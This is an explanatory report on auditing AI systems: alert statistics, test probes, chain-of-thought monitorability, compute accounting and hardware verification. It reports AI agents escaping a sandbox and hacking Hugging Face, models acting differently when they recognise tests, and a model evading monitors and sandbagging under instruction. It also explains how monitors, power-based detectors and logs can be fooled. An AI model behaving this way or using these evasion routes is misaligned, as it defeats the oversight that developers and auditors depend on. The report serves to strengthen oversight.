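| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | How often engineers accept changes without reading them | Users' intentions are unclear; much telemetry goes unused |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to open password files | Systems may behave deceptively |
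| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Customer data that agents copy into their prompts | Complex rules; little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on how junior programmers learn | Few agreed measures; developers lose sight of openly released models |

Other obstacles affect every category. Practitioners lack trusted standards, outsiders see little of a model's workings, systems change quickly, and monitoring costs money that competitors may not spend. Workshop participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people are under pressure to meet it, and the "streetlight effect", which is looking where data is easiest to get. The coding developer would show the streetlight effect if it watched spending closely because the bill arrives every day, but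 neglected unauthorised actions because checking for them requires a reviewer.

The participants did not settle basic questions, such as how often to measure, who should do it and who can act on a finding. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report records what practitioners and researchers said but does not measure how common each obstacle is. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, before the 2026 incidents with autonomous agents.

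### Why most alerts are false

The coding fleet is small, but a developer with a large deployment might log ten million agent actions a day. If one in 100,000 is a violation, there are 100 violations a day. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless actions. It then produces 80 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real, because harmless actions far outnumber violations.

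If two reviewers can read 300 alerts a day, as in the coding example, the developer would need 68 reviewers. A second stage can reduce the number of alerts before they reach the reviewers. Suppose a slower and more expensive model reads the whole task around each flagged action and keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones.

| Stage | Violations | Harmless actions | Share that are violations |
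|---|---|---|---|
| All logged actions | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 80 | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
| After the second stage | 72 | about 200 | 26% |

Two people can now read all 272 alerts, and about one in four is real. But the second stage can only discard alerts, so the system catches 72 violations instead of 80 and can't recover the 20 that the classifier missed. The calculation assumes that the two stages make different mistakes. If both use versions of the same model, the second may keep the first one's false alarms.

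With a second stage, the developer can use a more sensitive classifier. A classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions would produce about 50,000 false alerts, too many for any team to read. After the same second stage, about 85 true and 1,000 false alerts would remain. The developer would catch 13 more violations a day but need eight reviewers instead of two.

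None of this shows how many violations the classifier misses. In the original example, the 20 missed violations lie among almost ten million unflagged actions, or about one in 500,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 random unflagged actions a day would find one about every 500 days. Auditors therefore have to plant violations, or sample heavily from actions that scored just below the threshold. Planting violations measures only how often the classifier misses the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to plant.

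The arithmetic also suggests that a developer should set a limit on confirmed violations, corrected for the share the monitors miss, rather than on alerts, because that figure would follow the agents' behaviour much more closely. If real violations doubled, the classifier would produce 80 more alerts, an increase of less than 1%. If its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, perhaps because engineers started using a new programming language, it would produce 2,000 more. Changes in the number of alerts would therefore mostly reflect changes in the classifier's accuracy.

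### Rules over sequences, scheduled probes and identity checks

Some violations don't show in any single log entry. The coding developer might let its agents read customer records and download software from outside sites, but an agent that reads the records and then contacts an outside site could leak them. To catch this, the developer needs a rule about order, such as one that bars an agent that has read customer records from contacting any outside address until its task ends.

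Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, in *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems*, adapt techniques from formal methods to constraints of this kind. Formal methods use mathematics to check systems against exact rules. Their software can check stored logs or monitor an agent as it works. Predictive monitors estimate whether a violation is coming, and intervening monitors act before it happens. In their experiments, these two kinds of monitor reduced the rate of violations by agents built on language models.

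An exact rule suits an outside auditor, who can run it on the same logs and get the same answer as the developer. But it catches only sequences somebody anticipated, and it relies on complete logs. The developer should also record every intervention, for the same reason it should count attempted violations.

Logs also mix changes in a system with changes in what people ask of it. Unauthorised actions may rise in the week the company starts a security project, even if the agents are no worse than before. Scheduled probe tests help separate the two. An auditor gives the running system the same tasks every day and compares the results with a baseline from the day of approval. Since the tasks don't change, a lasting shift in the results points to a change in the system. The auditor should keep the tasks secret and send them through ordinary accounts so the developer can't prepare for them.

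An auditor must also confirm that the model in use is the one it examined. If the auditor has access to the model's files, it can compute their cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, and compare this with the hash from the day of the audit. Without the files, it can send the same prompts to the model in use and the model it examined, then compare their answers. This takes many prompts, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

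Even a perfect match does not rule out a change in the system's configuration. After some of its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during a cybersecurity task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The finding comes from OpenAI's own experiments, but a difference close to that size would justify the auditor also hashing the instructions, filters, tool list and permissions.

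### When a model recognises a test

Probes and planted violations are informative only if a system treats them like ordinary work. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators can no longer assume this. It describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 model wrote before acting. When they removed passages speculating about a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Under a limit of 15%, the model would have passed at 13.2% and failed at the other three rates.

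A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. Anthropic found signs of this in the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written remarks about being tested. Using another technique, which translates internal activity into text, Anthropic found signs of such recognition 16% of the time when the model never mentioned a test.

Logs of real work are less exposed to this problem than probes, because there is no test for the model to recognise. However, Rao and colleagues cite a warning that models might appear cooperative under observation and pursue other goals when detection is unlikely. Monitoring would restrain such a model only where it expected to be monitored, so the danger would lie in gaps in coverage. A developer could limit those gaps, for example by capping the share of agent activity that runs without a monitor.

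### When monitors cannot read a model's reasoning

Many monitors depend on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI uses "monitorability" for the extent to which this text reveals misbehaviour, and acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that monitorability has declined from Sol to Astra. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could underperform in tests unnoticed and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting the internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning.

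OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. But Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model, also reports decreases in OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

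Lower monitorability makes other safety figures harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which OpenAI presents as evidence of better alignment. Leaving false alarms aside, the number of flags is the number of violations multiplied by the share that the monitors catch. If Sol committed 100 violations and the monitors caught 80, Astra would receive half as many flags either by committing 50 violations with 80% caught or by committing 100 with only 40% caught.

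The first explanation is more likely, because OpenAI's monitors read actions as well as reasoning, and Astra was also better at staying within its permissions in OpenAI's other tests. But the halved count would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI published the share of planted violations that its monitors caught for each model. A developer could also make that share a condition of validity for its limit on flagged violations. If monitors caught 95% of planted violations by the old model and 70% by the new one, the developer would have to recalculate the limit.

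Future designs may leave monitors with less to read. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

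Apollo Research proposes letting outside evaluators see a model's raw chain of thought and its activations, the internal values it computes while producing an answer. It also proposes letting them train the model further and giving them versions with weaker safeguards. If a company can suppress a model's recognition of tests, outside evaluators should be able to do so too. The o3 experiment supports the case for deeper access, since it required editing the model's reasoning. Rao and colleagues cite another example, in which several teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

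Deeper access also has limits. Suppressing a model's recognition of tests alters the model, so evaluators no longer measure exactly what the developer deploys. Methods that read activations only estimate what a model recognised, and no independent record exists to check those estimates against. Apollo Research, which would benefit from the access it recommends, argues that these internal signals are harder to suppress through training than written text is, but training may still suppress them. Deeper access also requires a willing developer and secure facilities, most of which have not yet been built.

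OpenAI agrees that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Outside testing has already found gaps in a developer's monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring under an agreement announced in November 2026. Some limits can be measured without relying on the agent's reasoning. For example, a network device can count an agent's outside connections even if the agent recognises a test or doesn't write down its plans.

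### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running on the models got out, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led to an investigation. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

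OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage in an internal service, another alert led OpenAI to take the service offline and fix several weaknesses. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

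Several simple limits could have triggered an alarm before the attack. The limits are hypothetical, but the dates when they would first have been crossed come from OpenAI's account.

| Possible limit | First crossing | Days before 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between agents that should work separately | 12 May | 60 |
| No internet connection from a run that should have none | 26 May | 46 |
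| A run linked to a security alert stops until staff show that the alert is harmless | 27 June | 14 |
| A cap on agents' use of a shared internal service | By 4 July | 7 |
| No restart until staff understand everything the agents did | 7 July | 4 |

A limit that also counted attempts would have been exceeded on 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to reach the internet. The limit on connections is the most convincing of the five. It requires no judgement about a model's intentions, and it needs no statistics because the permitted number is zero. The limit on messages would be harder to apply, because OpenAI lets agents communicate in some runs and would have to separate those from the rest.

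The right limits are easy to choose after an incident, and an earlier alarm might have changed little. People at OpenAI saw the forbidden connections in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. In June the responders had an alert and a largely correct explanation of it, but no rule forced them to stop the run. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for severe alerts addresses this weakness.

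OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these evaluations, although they covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI refined its monitoring with hindsight about this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. The connection limit would have given 46 days' notice. A rule against agents using tools without a working monitor would have kept the evaluations from starting.

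Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May sightings, the June alert and the detection on 19 and 20 July, so most of the evidence on how well OpenAI noticed and responded comes from OpenAI itself. To measure detection delays, an auditor would need to set its own review period.

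The auditor would also need records that the agents could not access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool. A copy of the logs under the auditor's control would have remained available even if the agents had tampered with the originals.

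### California's count of incidents

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of failing to secure and monitor its tests and of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it.

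According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

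Even if both figures, 27 and 80, are accurate, they don't establish that OpenAI concealed the other incidents. It may have used a narrower definition for publication than for its answers to investigators. The figures also don't show how many test runs there were. Eighty incidents in a thousand runs would be an alarming rate, far higher than eighty in a hundred million, though even one incident could be serious. An auditor with the full incident log, a fixed definition and the number of runs could calculate the rate and explain the gap between the two figures.

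The complaint also describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent allegedly escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until people intervened. If this is accurate, detection was much faster than in July, and most of the delay now came from the response. Two hours is four times what the 30-minute rule allows, and long enough for about 30,000 more calls at the coding fleet's pace.

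## How computing power and other resources are accounted for

Software can stop a system at a resource limit without waiting for a person. Resource limits are easier for software to enforce than safety limits because a program can count tokens, hours, dollars and connections without judging what an agent was trying to do. Developers need to account for resources for each deployed system and for the whole company. A system's accounts cover tokens, running time, spending, parallel agents, credentials and network destinations, while the company's accounts cover chips, electricity and the workloads it declares.

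### Caps and alarms for a deployed system

A hard cap blocks further use automatically, whereas an alarm alerts a person and leaves the system running. The coding fleet could combine the two like this, again with invented figures:

| Resource | Alarm | Hard cap |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Three times the usual number for that type of task | Ten times the usual number |
| Running time | Four hours on one task | Eight hours on one task |
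| Spending | $60 a day for one agent | $100 a day for one agent; $9,500 for the fleet |
| Parallel agents | An agent tries to start another agent | 200 at once |
| Credentials | A request for one that the task does not need | Only those issued for the task, which expire when it ends |
| Network destinations | A refused connection | An approved list |

Legitimate tasks vary widely in the tokens and hours they take, so a tight cap would interrupt useful work, and an alarm gives better early warning. Credentials and network destinations can be limited strictly, since the developer can list what a task requires and refuse everything else. A refusal should still raise an alarm, because an agent that asks for the payroll password while fixing a web page has gone outside its task.

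A spending limit on the whole fleet can miss overspending by a single agent. If one of the 200 agents spends ten times its usual $40 in a day, the fleet's daily bill rises from $8,000 to $8,360, well below the $10,000 limit. The $60 alarm on each agent would catch the increase.

Caps work only if agents can't change them. An agent with an administrator's password could raise its own spending cap, so no agent should be able to read the credentials for the payment account or the scheduler that starts new agents. The auditor can test this by running an agent that tries to exceed every cap. Sudden cut-offs are also risky, because an agent that loses access halfway through moving a database may leave it damaged. The developer can reduce that risk by setting the cap far enough below the limit for the agent to finish or undo its current step.

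### What unexplained use can reveal

An agent that works outside its task usually uses resources to do so. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents overloaded a shared internal service several days before they attacked Hugging Face. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so a company that wanted to hide one would have to falsify its accounts. An auditor who finds unexplained use knows where to look, even if nobody predicted the type of misconduct, but still has to determine the cause.

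Harmful acts can also be very cheap. In week six the coding fleet made 2.5 million calls and spent $49,000, or about two cents a call. Its 175 unauthorised calls therefore cost about $3.40, which no spending limit could detect in the weekly bill.

Some harmful training is just as hard to see. Training a finished model of 70 billion parameters on another 10 million tokens can be enough to weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so this would take about 4 × 10^18 operations, which a cluster of 10,000 modern chips can do in about a second. Accounting for computing power is a check on large training runs, but a developer has to control small ones in other ways, such as by restricting who can copy the model's files.

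### A reconciliation for 10,000 chips

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) introduced compute accounting as a task for cloud providers, which can estimate a customer's computing use from data they already hold for billing. The formula in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates computing use by multiplying a chip's peak speed by its utilisation, the time it was active and the number of chips.

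Consider a developer with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Over 30 days the chips run at 40% utilisation, meaning that they perform 40% of the operations they could perform at peak speed:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

The developer declares training runs, experiments and customer traffic that add up to 9.6 × 10^24 operations. About 7.7 × 10^23, or 7% of the total, remain unexplained.

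That gap could be a hidden training run or a measurement error. Each percentage point of utilisation corresponds to about 2.6 × 10^23 operations, so a true utilisation of 37% instead of 40% would explain the gap. If the auditor knows utilisation only to within five percentage points, the uncertainty is about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, which is larger than the gap.

Whether this precision is good enough depends on the rule the auditor is checking. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose, and the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold is 10^25. The gap and the uncertainty together come to about 2.1 × 10^24 operations, so the auditor can rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations that month. But the gap alone is large enough for seven training runs of 10^23 operations. To rule out even one such run, the auditor would have to know utilisation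 to within 0.4 percentage points.

A developer could also spread a large run over many months. At 7.7 × 10^23 operations a month, the run would reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 in 13 months, so auditors have to add up the gaps as well as judge each one. The problem gets worse as companies add chips. For a company with a million such chips, five percentage points of utilisation amount to 1.3 × 10^26 operations a month, enough for 13 runs at the threshold.

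Part of the gap may come from counting different things. Chips often repeat calculations during training because that takes less memory than storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of a run declared as 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If 1.6 × 10^24 of the declared operations came from a run like that, the repeated work would explain the whole gap.

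A dishonest developer could falsely claim that it repeated work, and use the chips for something else. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that the auditor assume an efficient run, which leaves little room for such claims. An honest but inefficient developer would then be unable to account for some of its chip use, so they propose basing the assumption on the efficiency developers can achieve in practice and helping developers reach it.

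Reports can also come too late. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud providers report each customer's total twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, or to accredited auditors. The providers would probably also need to share information, since a customer could split a run among several of them. Half-yearly totals may suit export controls, but a developer could finish the 30-day run above and release the model months before anyone compared the figures.

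### Material accounting in nuclear plants

Nuclear inspectors have long worked with books that don't quite balance. For each period they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and measures 206 kg at the end. Four kilograms are unaccounted for. This can happen without theft, because scales and chemical samples have errors and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors therefore compare the difference with the error they expect. If the standard error is 3 kg, a difference of 4 kg is unremarkable, but inspectors also can't confidently exclude a loss of 8 kg, the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers might be enough to make a bomb.

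Even a balance of zero would not prove that no material is missing, since an operator could falsify its records. Inspectors therefore measure a random sample of the material themselves, and they use seals and cameras to detect unrecorded movement between measurements. An AI auditor who recalculates the developer's total from the developer's own utilisation figures has checked the arithmetic but not whether those figures are accurate.

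Large plutonium reprocessing plants face the same problem of scale as large AI companies. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% in a plant's material balance. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, that is 80 kg, or ten times the 8 kg the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. Taking more measurements at the same precision doesn't solve this, which is why the seals and cameras are so important.

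The comparison with nuclear material works best if the auditor keeps separate accounts for chips and operations. Chips resemble sealed fuel rods, which inspectors can count individually, so the expected discrepancy is zero. If a developer starts the month with 9,600 chips, receives 800 and retires 350, but the auditor finds only 10,000, then 50 are missing. At 40% utilisation, those 50 chips could perform 10^23 operations in about two months, and reconciling the remaining chips would not reveal it. Operations resemble nuclear powders and liquids, which plants have to measure with some error. Unlike plutonium, however, unused computing time cannot be stored, so an auditor cannot return later and measure what is left.

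### Signed logs, attestation and enclaves

In early proposals, the chips themselves would keep the records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that software built into AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chips' memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how they had produced those weights, and governments would track the chip supply chain to prevent secret stockpiling.

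Baker and colleagues expanded this into six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors for physical signals such as power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They designed these for rival states that expect each other to cheat. An auditor invited by a company can rely on contracts and site visits, so it may not need all six layers. But if the company is dishonest, the auditor faces the same technical problems.

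Signed logs are the most mature of the technical tools. Software signs every entry with a secret key and includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who later edits or deletes an entry breaks the chain of hashes. The auditor has to hold a recent hash, or the developer could rewrite the whole chain. An intact chain doesn't show whether the software recorded everything.

In attestation, a chip computes a hash of the software it loads and signs that hash with a key that should never leave the chip. An outsider can then check that the chip loaded the approved program. Confidential computing uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Together, attestation and secure enclaves would let an auditor run a secret test on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Baker and colleagues report that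 the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined. They also describe certificates in which a chip would attest that a model came from particular code and data.

The hardware is the weak point, and Baker and colleagues call its security record mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware security technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the chip itself after production, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Hardware is also harder to secure in an audit than in its usual setting, because the company being audited owns the chips and can tamper with them for years. The hardware checks in an AAL-4 audit would have to withstand such tampering.

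### Measuring chips by the power they draw

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the operator's software reads the chip's built-in counters, so it could invent the readings or replay them from an approved job. An auditor can avoid relying on that software by measuring the current directly with its own sensor on the power cable. In 2026 researchers studied using power measurements to estimate how much computing a chip does and to identify what kind.

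Estimating the amount of computation from power draw is difficult because operations use different amounts of energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on one Nvidia A100 chip, depending mostly on the number format. Even within one common format, energy use varied by a factor of two with the values that the chip multiplied. A cheating operator can therefore run its declared work on values that need less energy and use the savings for hidden work. When the researchers built pairs of honest and cheating runs that used the same total energy, the cheating runs hid up to 41% of what the machine could have done in that time. The theoretical maximum was 116%, which is above 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

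The ceiling falls to 5.9% only if the auditor re-runs the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and assumes both that the chip never cools to an idle state and that the hidden work resembles one of two workloads the researchers measured. No method of observing the clock is ready for use, and without one, re-running the work leaves the ceiling at about 100%. These figures are shares of a machine's capacity, so they compare directly with percentage points of utilisation. Even the best case is slightly worse than the five-point uncertainty in the worked example. Kimpson and colleagues tested individual chips and leave open how the ceiling extends to a whole data centre. They took their readings from the chip's built-in energy counter, which they trusted for the experiment. An outside meter would raise the ceiling because it also picks up cooling and power conversion.

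Power measurements are better for identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe to the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training is recognizable because power dips regularly, when the chip pauses its heavy arithmetic to update the model's weights.

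They then tried to disguise training as ordinary use. A classifier hardened against other disguises caught three of the four new ones at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small weight updates with ordinary use, and the classifier caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the power dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would be a drawback even if they escaped detection.

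A classifier of this kind needs examples of cheating to train on. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector only on the work that an operator had declared, so that anything else would set off an alarm. In a test also run on one H200, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

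The detector was easy to sabotage, however. The auditor has to record the declared work on the operator's own chip, and an operator who secretly trains a model during that recording teaches the detector to accept training. Adding 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold hid one of the evasive runs completely. The detector raised no extra alarms, so it appeared to work normally. A test with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem either, because the detector still caught more than 99% of such training. An auditor has to supervise the recording and plant test cases that resemble hidden work as closely as possible.

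Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself establish a violation. His test used one small model on one chip, while frontier developers run thousands of chips on constantly changing work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied entire data centres and concluded that a single outside meter can detect synchronised training and that hiding from it is expensive, but their power traces were simulated.

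### One-way links and a record of all traffic

A one-way data link, or data diode, is hardware that can carry information in only one direction. An optical version has a light source only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end. Operators of power plants and classified networks already use such links. The simplest use for an auditor of AI systems is to receive a live copy of the developer's logs. Agents that broke into the developer's monitoring tools would have no path to the auditor's copy. The link protects records only after they are sent, so entries falsified before then would still reach the auditor.

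Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world, hash all data entering or leaving, and send only the hashes to the auditor. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, would give the developer a copy of everything the auditor receives, and an isolator would stop the developer from interfering with the auditor's line. Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. The auditor could later pick hashes at random and require the developer to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility.

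If a share *p* of a developer's records is false, a random sample of *k* records contains at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that misreported one record in a thousand, however large the data centre.

Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small engineering team a few months. Its largest known leak is through the model's own output. Because of small rounding differences, an auditor can't reproduce every answer exactly, so a developer could hide information by choosing among the answers that would pass the auditor's check. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips at full output, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software with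 more exactly repeatable results would reduce the leak. The device also can't detect hidden work whose results stay in the building, such as a secret model that the company uses only for its own research.

### Re-running samples of training

An auditor can check whether a declared training run took place as described, which none of these sensors can show, by repeating part of it. The auditor starts from a version of the model saved partway through the run, repeats the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the next saved version. Because this check tests only declared work, Baker and colleagues pair it with power sensors meant to detect undeclared work.

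The same sampling formula shows how much computing the check requires. If the developer divides its training into 10,000 stretches and falsifies 1% of them, the auditor would have to repeat about 300, or 3% of the run, to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. If all 9.6 × 10^24 operations in the worked example were training, the check would take about 2.9 × 10^23 operations, nearly three times the EU's lower threshold. An auditor would need its own large cluster, or time on the developer's chips under close supervision.

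Chips may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so rounding can make the weights differ slightly even when training is repeated faithfully. The auditor therefore has to accept results within a tolerance, and a developer might fabricate saved versions of the model that fall inside it. Baker and colleagues list further tests for such forgeries but regard the problem as unsolved.

Auditors can already use the verification layers that depend on people. A hidden training run needs engineers, data-centre staff and managers, any of whom might report it. OpenAI credited 287 contributors on GPT-4, not counting those at Microsoft. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the quickest layers to set up, but can't say how well these would work against a small and loyal group. The protection will also weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, because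 a hidden run will then involve fewer people who could report it.

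## How to tell a breach from chance

Suppose an auditor reviews a sample of *n* agent actions and finds no violations. If the actions are independent and each has the same small probability *p* of being a violation, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

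To support the claim that a system meets a limit of one violation in 100,000 actions, the auditor needs about 300,000 reviewed actions without a violation. Two reviewers who together read 300 actions a day would take 1,000 days. A single violation raises the requirement to about 474,000 actions. Systems that comply with the limit would often fail this test. If a system's true violation rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 actions without a violation.

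By the same arithmetic, tests for common failures need fewer prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at the usual 5% error level, so AdvBench, a public test with 520 prompts, is large enough for that purpose. It is far too small to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate, because the worse model would get through the test with no harmful responses 77% as often as the better one.

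When there are violations to count, the auditor compares them with the number expected at the limit. In week six the coding fleet made 175 unauthorised calls out of 2.5 million, whereas a true rate at the limit of five per 100,000 would give 125 on average. If reviewers had read every call and the violations were independent, the probability of 175 or more at that rate would be below 1 in 50,000, so chance is a poor explanation. A 1% sample of the same week is much less informative. It would contain 1.25 violations on average at the limit and 1.75 at the true rate of seven per 100,000. Reviewers would find two or more in 36% of weeks at the limit and 52% at the higher rate.

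### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

An ordinary test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. If the auditor runs it on each day's data for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. Testing at the 0.17% level each day would keep that chance below 5%, but each daily test would then miss most real changes, and the auditor would have to fix the number of days in advance.

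Pooling the new data with the old doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, recalculated a standard statistical bound as data arrived. The bound was designed to be wrong 10% of the time, but the share of data streams on which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

Companies appear to make this mistake. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested what it describes as the industry's default method for watching an AI judge, a model that scores another model's outputs. The method repeats a test at the 5% significance level on a moving window of scores every time a new score arrives. It raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed.

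### A test that can run after every action

Abraham Wald developed a better approach in the 1940s for quality control in factories. In his sequential test, an inspector compares two explanations after every item and stops as soon as the evidence for one of them is strong enough. An auditor can use the same idea with these quantities:

- *p*₀ is the limit, here 1 violation in 100,000 actions.
- *p*₁ is a higher rate that the auditor wants to detect, here 3 in 100,000.
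- *n* is the number of actions reviewed so far.
- *k* is the number of violations among them.
- *M* is the evidence that the true rate is *p*₁ rather than *p*₀.

*M* = (*p*₁/*p*₀)^*k* × exp(−(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*n*)

Here exp(*x*) means *e*^*x*, where *e* is about 2.718. *M* starts at 1 and measures how many times more probable the record is at the higher rate than at the limit. Each violation multiplies it by three, and each 100,000 reviewed actions multiply it by about 0.14. With violations arriving at exactly their average pace, *M* develops like this:

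| Reviewed actions | Violations at three times the limit | *M* | Violations at the limit | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 | 3.7 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 200,000 | 6 | 13 | 2 | 0.16 |
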